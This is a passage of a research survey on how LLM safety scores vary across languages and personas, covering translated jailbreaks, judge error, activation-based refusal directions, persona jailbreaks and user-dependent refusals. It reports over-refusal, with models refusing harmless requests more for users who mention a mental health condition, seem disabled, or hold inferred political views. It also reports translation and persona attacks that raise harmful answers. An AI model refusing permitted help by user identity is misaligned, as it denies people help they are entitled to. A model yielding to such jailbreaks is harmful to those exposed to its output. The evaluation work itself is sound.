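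The two tests used different requests and different judges. *Refusal Direction is Universal* translated the answers back into English and used a model called WildGuard to grade them. *A Translational Note* used a small version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The most likely explanation is that the two tests treat deflections differently. "Complied" may cover any answer that isn't a refusal, whereas a safety classifier can mark a confused but harmless answer as safe. If Llama answered most of the Yoruba requests with confused or irrelevant text, both results could be right.

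The choice of requests matters even within one collection. *A Translational Note* took its requests from HarmBench, as did Neuwinger and colleagues. In *A Translational Note*, the unsafe answers were concentrated among requests that came with background text. Neuwinger and colleagues left those requests out because they don't fit into templates, so their results can't show whether the models they tested have the same weakness.

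Similar averages can be just as misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's mean over the 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal* is 13.8%, close to the 15.9% that Neuwinger and colleagues found before training. But Yoruba alone accounts for 43% of the 13.8% figure, and the mean without it would be 8.5%.

### Newer commercial models

Some recent commercial models show almost no gap. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on 190 harmful requests, translating different parts of each prompt to give nine mixtures of languages. The model refused 97.4% to 99.5% of the requests, depending on the mixture. Marx and Dunaiski likewise found few harmful answers to single translated requests in four African languages.

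Other results for commercial models are the opposite of those from 2023. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages. English was the safest language for the open models but among the least safe for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), 22 of 61 model configurations were most vulnerable in English.

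These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that models become less safe as a language's resources shrink. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a consistent body of work supporting that rule, and the rule fits the results for GPT-4 in 2023 and Apertus-v1.5-8B in 2026. It doesn't fit Olmo's problems in Greek or the joint test's poor jailbreak results in Japanese and Korean. The evidence is much stronger for the weaker claim that a good score in English doesn't guarantee a good score in other languages. It is weakest for claims about which model is safest across languages, since changing only the denominator changed Migone's rankings.

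A model that refuses translated requests may still be affected by language in other ways. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten models that could fetch web pages before answering. The models fetched pages for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% of those in other languages. Commercial models refused 49.1% of the time after fetching an English page and 43.2% after fetching a translated one, while mid-sized open models refused slightly more often after fetching a translated page (33.4%, compared with 31.6%). A test that translates only the user's request would miss the effect of the page's language.

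## What a safety score in another language measures

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of a set of requests in English and 15% of the same requests translated into Swahili. Its safety training may work less well in Swahili, but a bad translation may also have changed the meaning of some requests, or the judge may make more mistakes in Swahili. A low rate in Swahili would be just as hard to interpret, because a model that barely understands the language can get a low rate by answering with nonsense.

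### Comparing like with like

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each estimate is accurate. In their medical example, nobody would prefer a new drug because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old drug's three-year rate. Their paper is about comparing models and jailbreaks, but the same conditions apply to comparing languages.

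A test that tries each request in several languages gives a model more chances to fail than a test that tries it once in English. The 79% that Yong and colleagues found for GPT-4 allowed four attempts per request, so a fair comparison would allow four in English too. Extra attempts can greatly raise the failure rate. When Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta, 50 times each, at least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model, with a similar number of attempts but a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% and most of the others stayed under 60%.

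Accuracy depends partly on whether the "harmful" requests really are harmful. Those 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, answering only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

Accuracy also depends on the judge. Let a be the true share of harmful answers, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of other answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. On average, the measured rate is

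t·a + f·(1 − a)

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are harmful in both English and Yoruba. The judge catches 95% of the harmful answers in English but only 60% in Yoruba, and it wrongly flags 2% of the other answers in both languages. The measured rates are then

English: 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80 ≈ 20.6%

Yoruba: 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80 ≈ 13.6%

The model looks a third safer in Yoruba, although it is equally unsafe in both languages. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system tested. A multilingual test also needs to report it for each language.

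### Item response theory

Exam boards have a similar problem. A pupil who gets 60% on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 70% on an easy exam. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the record of who got which question right. In the simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(θ − β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

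Here θ is the pupil's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is σ(0), or 50%.

Exam boards also use the theory to find unfair questions. They look for questions on which pupils of equal ability do differently depending on their group. For example, a mathematics question about cricket may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game, even if they are just as good at mathematics.

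*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, by Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford University, applies this method to safety tests. Language models take the place of pupils, harmful prompts replace questions, and a safe answer counts as correct. The researchers used the 315 prompts in MultiJail, in English and nine other languages. They tested 16 commercial models, mostly small and fast ones, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most of the models at four settings that control how much the answers vary, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, giving about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 judged whether the answers were safe.

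For prompt i, configuration j and language L, the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

| Symbol | Meaning | Pattern in the answers that raises it |
|---|---|---|
| θ_j | How safe the configuration is in English | The configuration handles most English prompts safely |
| δ_jL | How much safer the configuration is in language L than its English results and the other terms predict | The configuration does better in L than similar ones do |
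| β_i | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | Many configurations fail on the prompt in English |
| γ_L | How much harder prompts are in language L generally | Most configurations do worse on most prompts in L |
| τ_iL | How much harder this one prompt is in language L, beyond γ_L | Many configurations fail on the prompt in L but not in English |
| α_i | How sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones | Safer configurations nearly always pass and the others nearly always fail |

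The researchers set δ, γ and τ to zero for English, so every other language is measured against it.

In an invented example, α is 1, θ is 2 and everything else is zero in English, so the probability of a safe answer is σ(2), or about 0.88. In another language, γ rises to 0.3 and τ to 1.5, and the probability falls to σ(2 − 1.8) = σ(0.2), or about 0.55. With γ alone it would have been σ(1.7), or about 0.85, so nearly all of the drop comes from this one prompt rather than from the language in general. An attack success rate would show only that failures had risen from 12% to 45%.

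The method needs some prompts that are about equally hard in every language. Without them, nobody could tell whether Swahili makes all prompts harder (a high γ) or each prompt has its own gap in Swahili (a high τ everywhere). A standard selection procedure found none, so the researchers used a looser one of their own to pick 40 prompts, called anchors, and kept their τ close to zero.

That procedure can choose worse anchors than a random draw would. In one simulation, half of the prompts had a gap, and every gap made the prompt harder. Of the anchors the procedure chose, 60% had a gap. With a mix of gaps like the one in the real data, 27% of the anchors had one, but the researchers had estimated that mix using their own anchors.

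### Models that were least safe in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for xAI's Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Anthropic's Claude. A model behaves much the same across its settings, so counting models is more informative. With one setting per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models. If language made no difference, you would expect one or two.

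The gap was large for Grok. Its attack success rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Its rates in English and Bengali were 35.4% and 18.8% without step-by-step reasoning, and 10.0% and 6.8% with it.

English was also the least safe language when Zhang and colleagues combined all the configurations, but that result depends heavily on which models they chose. Grok accounts for 16 of the 61 configurations, so its 9.7-point gap between English and Bengali adds 9.7 × 16/61, or about 2.5 points, to the combined gap. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the 2023 studies.

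The researchers repeated the test with a second collection, XSafety, which used machine translation. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, now out of 53, but eight Grok configurations had dropped out of that group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversal is not limited to Grok. It also suggests that the reversal depends on the test as well as the model. XSafety shares only four of its ten languages with MultiJail, so English was compared with mostly different languages.

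Failure to understand the other languages probably doesn't explain Grok's attack success rates in them. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, flagged 4.0% of Grok's answers in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and 0.7% in Bengali as showing incomprehension. Leaving these answers out changed each attack success rate by less than one percentage point. Even if all the flagged Javanese answers had been harmful, the rate in Javanese would have been about 19.5%, still below the 22.0% for English.

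Judge error is also unlikely to explain a gap as large as Grok's. Two authors labelled 300 answers themselves, and their judgments of whether an answer was safe matched GPT-5.2's 93.2% and 96.6% of the time. The evidence for DeepSeek is much weaker. Its attack success rate was only 2.8% at the standard setting, 2.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and 3.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A ranking of ten languages based on so few failures could easily change with the judge.

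Zhang and colleagues do not know what causes the reversal. The prompts were written in English and may be most effective in English, but that should affect every company's models. The companies may also have balanced helpfulness and safety differently.

### Gaps on particular prompts

Excluding the anchors, 44% of the prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's general effect, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Bengali is in that lower range, although it counts as low-resource like Javanese and Swahili.

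Language and type of harm together explain only 8.2% of the variation in τ. The rest comes from differences between individual prompts, and it is not mostly noise, because estimates from two halves of the data agreed closely. A table of attack success rates by language and type of harm would therefore not show most of the pattern in these gaps.

Bad translation explains little of the variation in τ overall. The correlation between τ and automatic scores of translation quality was about −0.10. Squaring that gives the share of the variation in τ that the scores can account for, which is about 1%. Native speakers also rated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations, and their ratings had an even weaker correlation with τ. No native speakers rated the translations into Javanese or Swahili, the languages where the gaps were most common.

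A few severe mistranslations did produce extreme values. In Bengali, a question about stealing a car became one about warming it up, and a question about illegal drugs became one about medicine. For the car question, 57% of the answers counted as unsafe, even though the translation had lost most of the harmful meaning. Of the 50 most extreme cases that native speakers had rated, six were bad translations, compared with about two expected by chance. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the translations they checked, a high rate for a collection supposedly translated by native speakers.

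Cultural differences may explain some of the other gaps. Native speakers examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers, while the other 18 remain unexplained.

Some of the prompts may not be harmful in any language. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts (14.3%) as harmless or mostly harmless, including a request for help stopping criminals from using the writer's credit card. The top two grades on the judge's scale both required a refusal, so a model that refused this request would have scored as safe. The scale had no grade for a helpful answer to a harmless question.

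Judge error probably contributes to some of the largest gaps. The three judges disagreed on 17.7% of the answers in the 100 most extreme cases, compared with 9.8% elsewhere. They also disagreed most often in Javanese (16.0%), the language with the most gaps.

The gaps help predict answers that the statistical model has not seen. When the researchers hid a random fifth of the data, the full model gave a safe answer a higher probability than an unsafe one about 94% of the time, compared with 89% without τ. But when they hid all of one company's language models, a simple table of how other language models had handled each prompt in each language did slightly better than the full model (86% against 83%). A developer with a new language model might therefore learn as much from the table.

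Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, where the same configuration more often gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. Running each prompt only once is therefore a less reliable test in these languages.

### The same question with other requests

Atil and colleagues found a weaker English reversal for Claude Sonnet 4 than for Grok. Claude gave unsafe answers to 12 of 200 HarmBench requests in English (6.0%), as many as in Swahili and more than in any other language. It gave the fewest in Bengali, with three (1.5%). Chance could explain much of the difference between English and Bengali, since these are the highest and lowest of ten small counts.

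The result also disappeared with other requests. On the 520 requests in AdvBench, Claude gave two unsafe answers in English, four in Bengali and eight in Swahili. The open models had much larger gaps in the usual direction. On HarmBench, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 6.0% of requests in English and 54.0% in Bengali.

On HarmBench, the larger of two Qwen 2.5 models was safer than the smaller one in every language except Swahili, where it gave unsafe answers to 39.5% of requests, compared with 17.0% for the smaller model. Perhaps the smaller model knew too little Swahili to give harmful help. Atil and colleagues did not publish the share of invalid answers, so we can't tell from the published rates whether this is the reason.

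### How deflection makes a weak model look safe

To catch this problem, Akinode and colleagues counted deflections separately in TukaBench. The benchmark includes 100 requests from an existing English collection, the same 100 adapted to African settings, and 343 new ones about African institutions and events. They tested 16 models and used GPT-4.1 to judge the responses.

| | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Deflected, English | Deflected, African languages |
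|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 56.3% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Grok 4 | 23.1% | 9.0% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

GPT-3.5 looked slightly safer in the African languages than in English by attack success rate alone, but its refusal rate fell by more than two-thirds as deflections replaced refusals. Across all 16 models, attack success rose by an average of only 1.4 points, while refusals fell by 15.4.

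Results on harmless requests show that deflection is mostly a failure to understand. GPT-4o deflected 13% of harmless requests in English, 39% in Amharic and 40% in Yoruba, which avoidance of dangerous topics would not explain.

Deflection can also reverse the ranking of languages. Native speakers labelled 250 answers in each of six languages, from five models. The last column below gives the harmful share of the answers that were not deflections.

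| Language | Harmful | Refused | Deflected | Harmful, without deflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 32% |
| Igbo | 22.0% | 26.8% | 51.2% | 45% |
| Hausa | 47.6% | 42.8% | 9.6% | 53% |
| Chichewa | 41.6% | 36.4% | 22.0% | 53% |
| Yoruba | 34.4% | 26.8% | 38.8% | 56% |
| Amharic | 21.6% | 15.2% | 63.2% | 59% |

Amharic has the lowest attack success rate of the six languages, but the highest when deflections are left out. The attack success rate estimates how often someone gets harmful help today. The last column comes closer to measuring how well safety training works on requests the model understands, although those requests may be easier or harder than the rest.

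A newer model may understand requests that an older one deflected. On the new African requests in Amharic, Grok 3 deflected about half and gave harmful answers 13.1% of the time. Grok 4.3 deflected only 27% but gave harmful answers 18.4% of the time. In English, the rate of harmful answers fell from 38.5% to 23.6% between the same two versions.

Akinode and colleagues also found that requests adapted to African settings drew more harmful answers than plain translations, and concluded that tests based only on translation underestimate the risk. But the adapted requests also worked better in English. The success rate of attacks on GPT-4o rose from 3% to 23% in English, and from an average of 15% to 28% in the African languages. In item response theory terms, most of this increase is a higher β, because the adapted requests are harder in every language. This may be partly because they contain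 more names and details than the originals.

Grok 4's results seem to support the English reversal, but much of the apparent reversal may be judge error. The judge labelled fewer of its answers harmful in the African languages than in English and more of them refusals, so deflection can't explain the difference. Native speakers labelled a sample of its answers in the African languages and found 20.0% harmful and 52.7% refused, compared with the judge's 9.0% and 78.7% for the full set. The sample had only 50 prompts per language and may have been harder than the full set. But across all models, the judge agreed with the native speakers on only 65% of answers, and on 57% in Amharic.

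### What happens inside the model

Two papers from 2026 examine models' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text, to explain why models fail to refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages. One concludes that models represent the harm in these requests but fail to act on it. The other concludes that the requests barely connect with the representation of harm that the model learned in English.

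*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) studied three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they could usually tell the two apart. But these averages hide Qwen's results in Yoruba, where it refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, which suggests that it could hardly distinguish them.

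The researchers averaged the activations for harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless prompts, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. In most of the 23 languages, including some where the models rarely refused, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one over 85% of the time. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range associated with refusal.

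A high score might reflect the topic or style of harmful prompts rather than harmfulness itself, so Aziz and colleagues also changed the activations. When they removed the direction, Qwen refused almost no harmful requests in high-resource languages, and the other two models refused fewer than 15%. Adding the direction restored many refusals in low-resource languages, though it had to be added more strongly there. They then built a classifier that decides when to add the direction, and adjusted it with 64 labelled examples per language. Refusals of harmful requests in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

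The remaining failures do not all fit the paper's title. For Gemma, the classifier misclassified 94% of these prompts as harmless, which may mean that the model represented the harm too weakly. For Qwen, the classifier correctly flagged about two-thirds of them, but the model still did not refuse after the researchers added the direction. The study also has no category for deflection, so some of the responses counted as failures to refuse may have been nonsense rather than harmful help.

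Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared English with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed the direction from safe to harmful prompts separately in each language and measured how much of the English direction each of the others retained:

retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

Here r is the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe prompts, and the dot multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. If the other language's difference were identical to the English one, the share would be 100%. For Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, it was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and 27% for Swahili in Llama. Requests rewritten to suit the local culture gave nearly the same directions as literal translations, so unfamiliar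 cultural references can't be the main cause of the low shares.

The two results can both be true. Suppose that harmful and safe prompts differ along the English direction by an average of 10 units in English but only 0.8 units in Hausa, so the retained share is 8%. If the scores within each group of Hausa prompts have a standard deviation of 0.4, the gap is twice the standard deviation, and a harmful prompt will still outscore a safe one about 92% of the time.

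This doesn't work when the retained share is negative, which means harmful prompts score lower on average than safe ones. That happened for literal translations in half of the 12 combinations. The papers do disagree here, since both tested Llama and Qwen2.5 in Swahili and Amharic. Their different methods may explain why. Aziz and colleagues took their direction from ten languages, at the layer where removing it had the most effect. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from English alone and reported their main results for layer 16 in every model.

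Aziz and colleagues have stronger evidence about causes because they changed the activations and saw the models' behaviour change. Oppong and colleagues only observed activations, and they acknowledge that their results are correlational. They also warn that the models split Amharic words into many small fragments, which may distort the measurements. But they describe a fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral clearly understood a harmful request and complied. Like Aziz and colleagues, they attribute this to a failure to connect understanding with refusal.

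The difference affects how developers can fix the model. If it already represents the harm, a few dozen examples may be enough to adjust its threshold for refusing. If it doesn't, developers probably need much more training data in that language. Both papers studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Neither explains why Grok would be less safe in English than in Bengali, and outside researchers can't run the same tests on Grok 4 because they can't access its activations.

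## Refusals that depend on who the user or the model appears to be

A persona can belong to the model or to the user. Companies usually assign the model's persona in a system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before the user's first message. Users can reveal theirs by describing themselves, or through their name, dialect or the football team they support.

Many safety tests include neither kind of persona. They send each request on its own, with no instructions to the model and no information about the user, so a failure that appears only with a persona can't affect the score. Yet companies routinely give their chatbots instructions, and some chatbots remember facts about their users.

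In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues put harmful questions to three open models. The models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions asked on their own, but to between 65.3% and 88.5% when a jailbreak also assigned them a persona likely to comply. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which runs classic psychology experiments on language models, reports that assigning either of two ordinary personas also sharply reduced refusals compared with assigning none.

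### Personas assigned to the model

In March 2023, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues assigned 90 personas to GPT-3.5 and collected over 500,000 answers (*Toxicity in ChatGPT*, 2023). Most prompts asked for a comment, usually a negative one, about a country, religion, profession or other group. Software rated the toxicity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers estimated how often the model answered instead of refusing.

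| Assigned persona | Toxicity | Chance of answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |

The rows for businesspeople and dictators are averages over several personas and hide differences between them. Among male politicians, for example, toxicity ranged from 0.13 for Nelson Mandela to 0.35 for Richard Nixon. The results also depended on the task. When the model completed unfinished sentences, dictators scored 0.16 and businesspeople 0.11. Where the researchers collected more than one answer, they used the most toxic one for these scores, so a typical comment was probably milder.

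An assigned persona can also make a model refuse harmless questions. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested four models with 19 personas on 24 question sets in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. GPT-3.5 scored 33% lower as "a physically-disabled person" than as "an able-bodied person". Of its errors as a disabled person, 58% were refusals to answer, often because of the persona's supposed limits. When asked directly, the same model answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability.

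The gap between the best and worst personas was 36%, but averages over the 24 subjects hid larger drops in individual subjects. As "a religious person", the model scored about 35% lower overall than as "a human", and 69% lower in college chemistry. As "an Asian person", its score changed little overall but fell almost 20% in some subjects. A test without personas would not have revealed these drops, because the model scored about the same with no persona as it did as "a human". GPT-4-Turbo was the least affected of the four models, but its accuracy fell on at least one set of questions for 42% of the personas.

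Newer evidence is mixed. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured over-refusal in 16 open models with 15 personas. The models had to classify texts, for instance by how offensive they were. These are the refusal rates on that task for the five models with the largest reported increases:

| Model | No persona | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 75.0% | 87.4% |
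| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.0% | 3.8% |

A developer who tested the last three models with bare prompts would have found almost no over-refusal.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues nevertheless conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas. The choice of model explained most of the variation in refusals, followed by the task and then the persona. Later Llama and Qwen models refused almost nothing, although Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma. But this ranking comes from averaging over 16 models, six of which hardly refused with or without a persona, so it is a poor guide to how much personas matter in a particular model such as Qwen 1.5 32B. Models also differed in which personas they refused most often. For Llama models these were Black and white personas, and for Qwen 1.5 32B they were transgender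 and non-binary ones.

Some of these refusals may be reasonable. The prompts asked how, say, a Black person would classify a text, which requires the model to generalise about a group. That differs from telling the model to be a Black person, and even more from having a Black user.

### Drift from the default character

Companies train chatbots to behave as a helpful assistant, but a model can move away from that character even when no one assigns it another. To measure this, Lu and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, recorded the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B as each model answered the same 240 questions in its normal character and in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the normal character and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The further an answer's activations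 lie along this axis, the more the model is acting as the assistant.

Other language models then played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. A safety score averaged over mostly coding conversations could therefore hide a problem in the therapy-like or philosophical ones.

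Models tended to give more harmful answers the further they drifted from the assistant character, but drift is not harmful in itself. The researchers gave the models 2,750 combinations of roles and opening questions, and followed each with harmful questions. The correlation between a model's distance from the assistant character and its rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The kind of role also matters. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models gave more harmful answers as "demon".

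To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the minimum. If v has length 1, the minimum is 5 and the position is 3, the formula moves the activations 2 units towards the assistant. If the position is 7, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, applying this minimum cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. But the researchers chose the settings using the same kinds of tests, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. The jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time at first, so a 60% cut would leave a quarter to a third of them working.

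Models may be less stable when coding than these conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially. A few did so almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one model hardly changed.

### The same request from different users

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested whether GPT-3.5 refuses some users more than others. They had the model write five short biographies for each of several groups, defined by age, gender, ethnicity, politics or support for an American football team. Each conversation began with a biography, such as that of Sarah, a Minnesota Vikings fan from the Midwest, followed by a request. Every group had the same requests: 45 for censored information, such as how people cheat in tests, and 30 for each side of American politics.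 They used GPT-4o to check more than 225,000 conversations for refusals.

Politics had the clearest effect:

| Refusal rate | Right-leaning requests | Left-leaning requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative users | 44% | 68% | 56% |
| Liberal users | 76% | 40% | 58% |
| Average | 60% | 54% | 57% |

The model refused right-leaning requests from liberals 32 percentage points more often than from conservatives, and left-leaning requests from conservatives 28 points more often than from liberals. These gaps nearly cancel, so the average refusal rates for the two groups differ by only two points. Kearns and colleagues warned that such gaps could cancel completely, and these results from a real product come close. The refusal rates are unusually high because the researchers kept only requests that the model refused for some users and not for others.

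The model also refused Asian-American users more often than other ethnic groups. It refused women more often than men when they asked for censored information, and refused users aged 55 to 64 least often. It refused right-leaning requests more often when they came from teenagers than from older users.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model was inferring people's politics from other traits. For each biography, they listed the refusal rate on every request and calculated how closely that list matched the lists for conservative and liberal users:

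inferred conservatism = correlation with conservatives − correlation with liberals

A biography with correlations of 0.5 and 0.7 would score −0.2, meaning the model treated that user more like a liberal than a conservative. The model treated older users as more conservative than younger ones, men as more conservative than women, and white users as the most conservative ethnic group. A Cuban-American user scored −0.05, while the other four Latino users scored between −0.21 and −0.28. Cuban-Americans lean more Republican than other Latinos, but this result comes from a single biography.

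Football fans followed a similar pattern. The scores correlated at 0.42 with the actual politics of each team's supporters, which accounts for about 18% of the variation and leaves most of it unexplained. The model refused Los Angeles Chargers fans most often for every type of request. It refused them 5% more than Philadelphia Eagles fans on requests for censored information, 7% more on right-leaning requests and 10% more on left-leaning ones.

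The Chargers result is less secure than the political one. The team with the highest refusal rate out of 32 will look unusual partly by chance, and each team had only five biographies. When the researchers compared two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, refusals of requests for censored information differed significantly between the sets, but refusals of political requests did not. Some of the reported differences by gender, ethnicity or team on requests for censored information may therefore come from the details of a few biographies.

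Adding a biography made the model less likely to use stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and more likely to change the subject, but it did not lower the overall refusal rate. Teenagers received the fewest stock refusals of any age group, so a test that searched only for those phrases would have overstated the model's willingness to help them.

### What the model infers about the user

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, studied how a model's impression of the user affects what it discloses. Given 100 requests, most of them harmful, Llama 2 13B answered or began to answer 39%. The rate usually fell when users described themselves as selfish or lawless. Of four well-meaning personas, only "curious" raised it significantly. Self-descriptions also tended to increase refusals of the harmless requests, which made up about a tenth of the total.

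The researchers also directly changed the model's internal representation of the user. This had larger effects, raising the rate to as much as 52%. The model therefore sometimes refused to give one user a dangerous answer that it would give another. The exact rates are uncertain because human graders agreed only moderately on which answers were harmful (0.415 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

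*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect from altering only the model's internal estimate of the user's intent. This changed how often the model refused the same request, whereas changing its estimates of unrelated traits did not. Refusals levelled off before reaching zero, so the request itself still affected whether the model refused.

### Results for recent models

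*CyberDualEval* (2026), the newest of these tests, gave four models 50 cybersecurity tasks, with the user claiming to be a student, a company's security engineer, a hired security tester or a researcher building a benchmark. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each behaved almost the same whichever role the user claimed, while the other two models varied more.

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) found larger effects in slightly older models. The study gave AI agents, which can use tools as well as write text, 176 harmful tasks and a harmless version of each. Some prompts began with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading, films and travel. Others added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to the biography.

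| Refusal rate | No biography | Biography | Biography and mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmless tasks | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmful tasks | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, harmless tasks | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, harmful tasks | 88.6% | 90.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.2, harmful tasks | 48.9% | 52.8% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek 3.2, harmful tasks | 47.7% | 56.8% | 61.9% |

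Opus refused two more harmful tasks with the longer biography than with no biography, but it also refused 32 more harmless ones. A test with only harmful tasks would have shown a slight improvement in safety without showing that users got less help with harmless tasks.

Over half of the increase on harmless tasks came from the ordinary biography, so prejudice about mental illness can't fully explain it. The health sentence added a modest effect that was not always statistically significant. In a smaller test, mentioning a physical disability or chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect. When Yildirim added a jailbreak, DeepSeek refused no tasks with any of the biographies.

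Other tests have found that models over-refuse particular users. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that Claude withheld information more often from less educated users. *Who's Asking?* (2025), a paper about factual questions, describes a model that correctly answered a question about Parkinson's disease but refused when a retiree asked it, apparently because it treated the question as a request for medical advice.

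Personal details can also have the opposite effect. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that what a chatbot remembers about a user's feelings or circumstances can make a harmful request seem more justified.

### How opposite errors cancel

Suppose the pharmacy adds a chatbot and tests it with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Sent without a persona, the chatbot refuses all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, so it refuses 50% in total. The pharmacy then repeats the test with two user personas:

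| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | All requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| User says they are a nurse | 80 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 40% |
| User mentions depression | 100 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60% |
| Both | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The average refusal rate is still 50%, the same as it was without personas and as it would be for a perfect chatbot. But the chatbot now gives 20 harmful answers to supposed nurses and refuses 20 harmless requests from people with depression.

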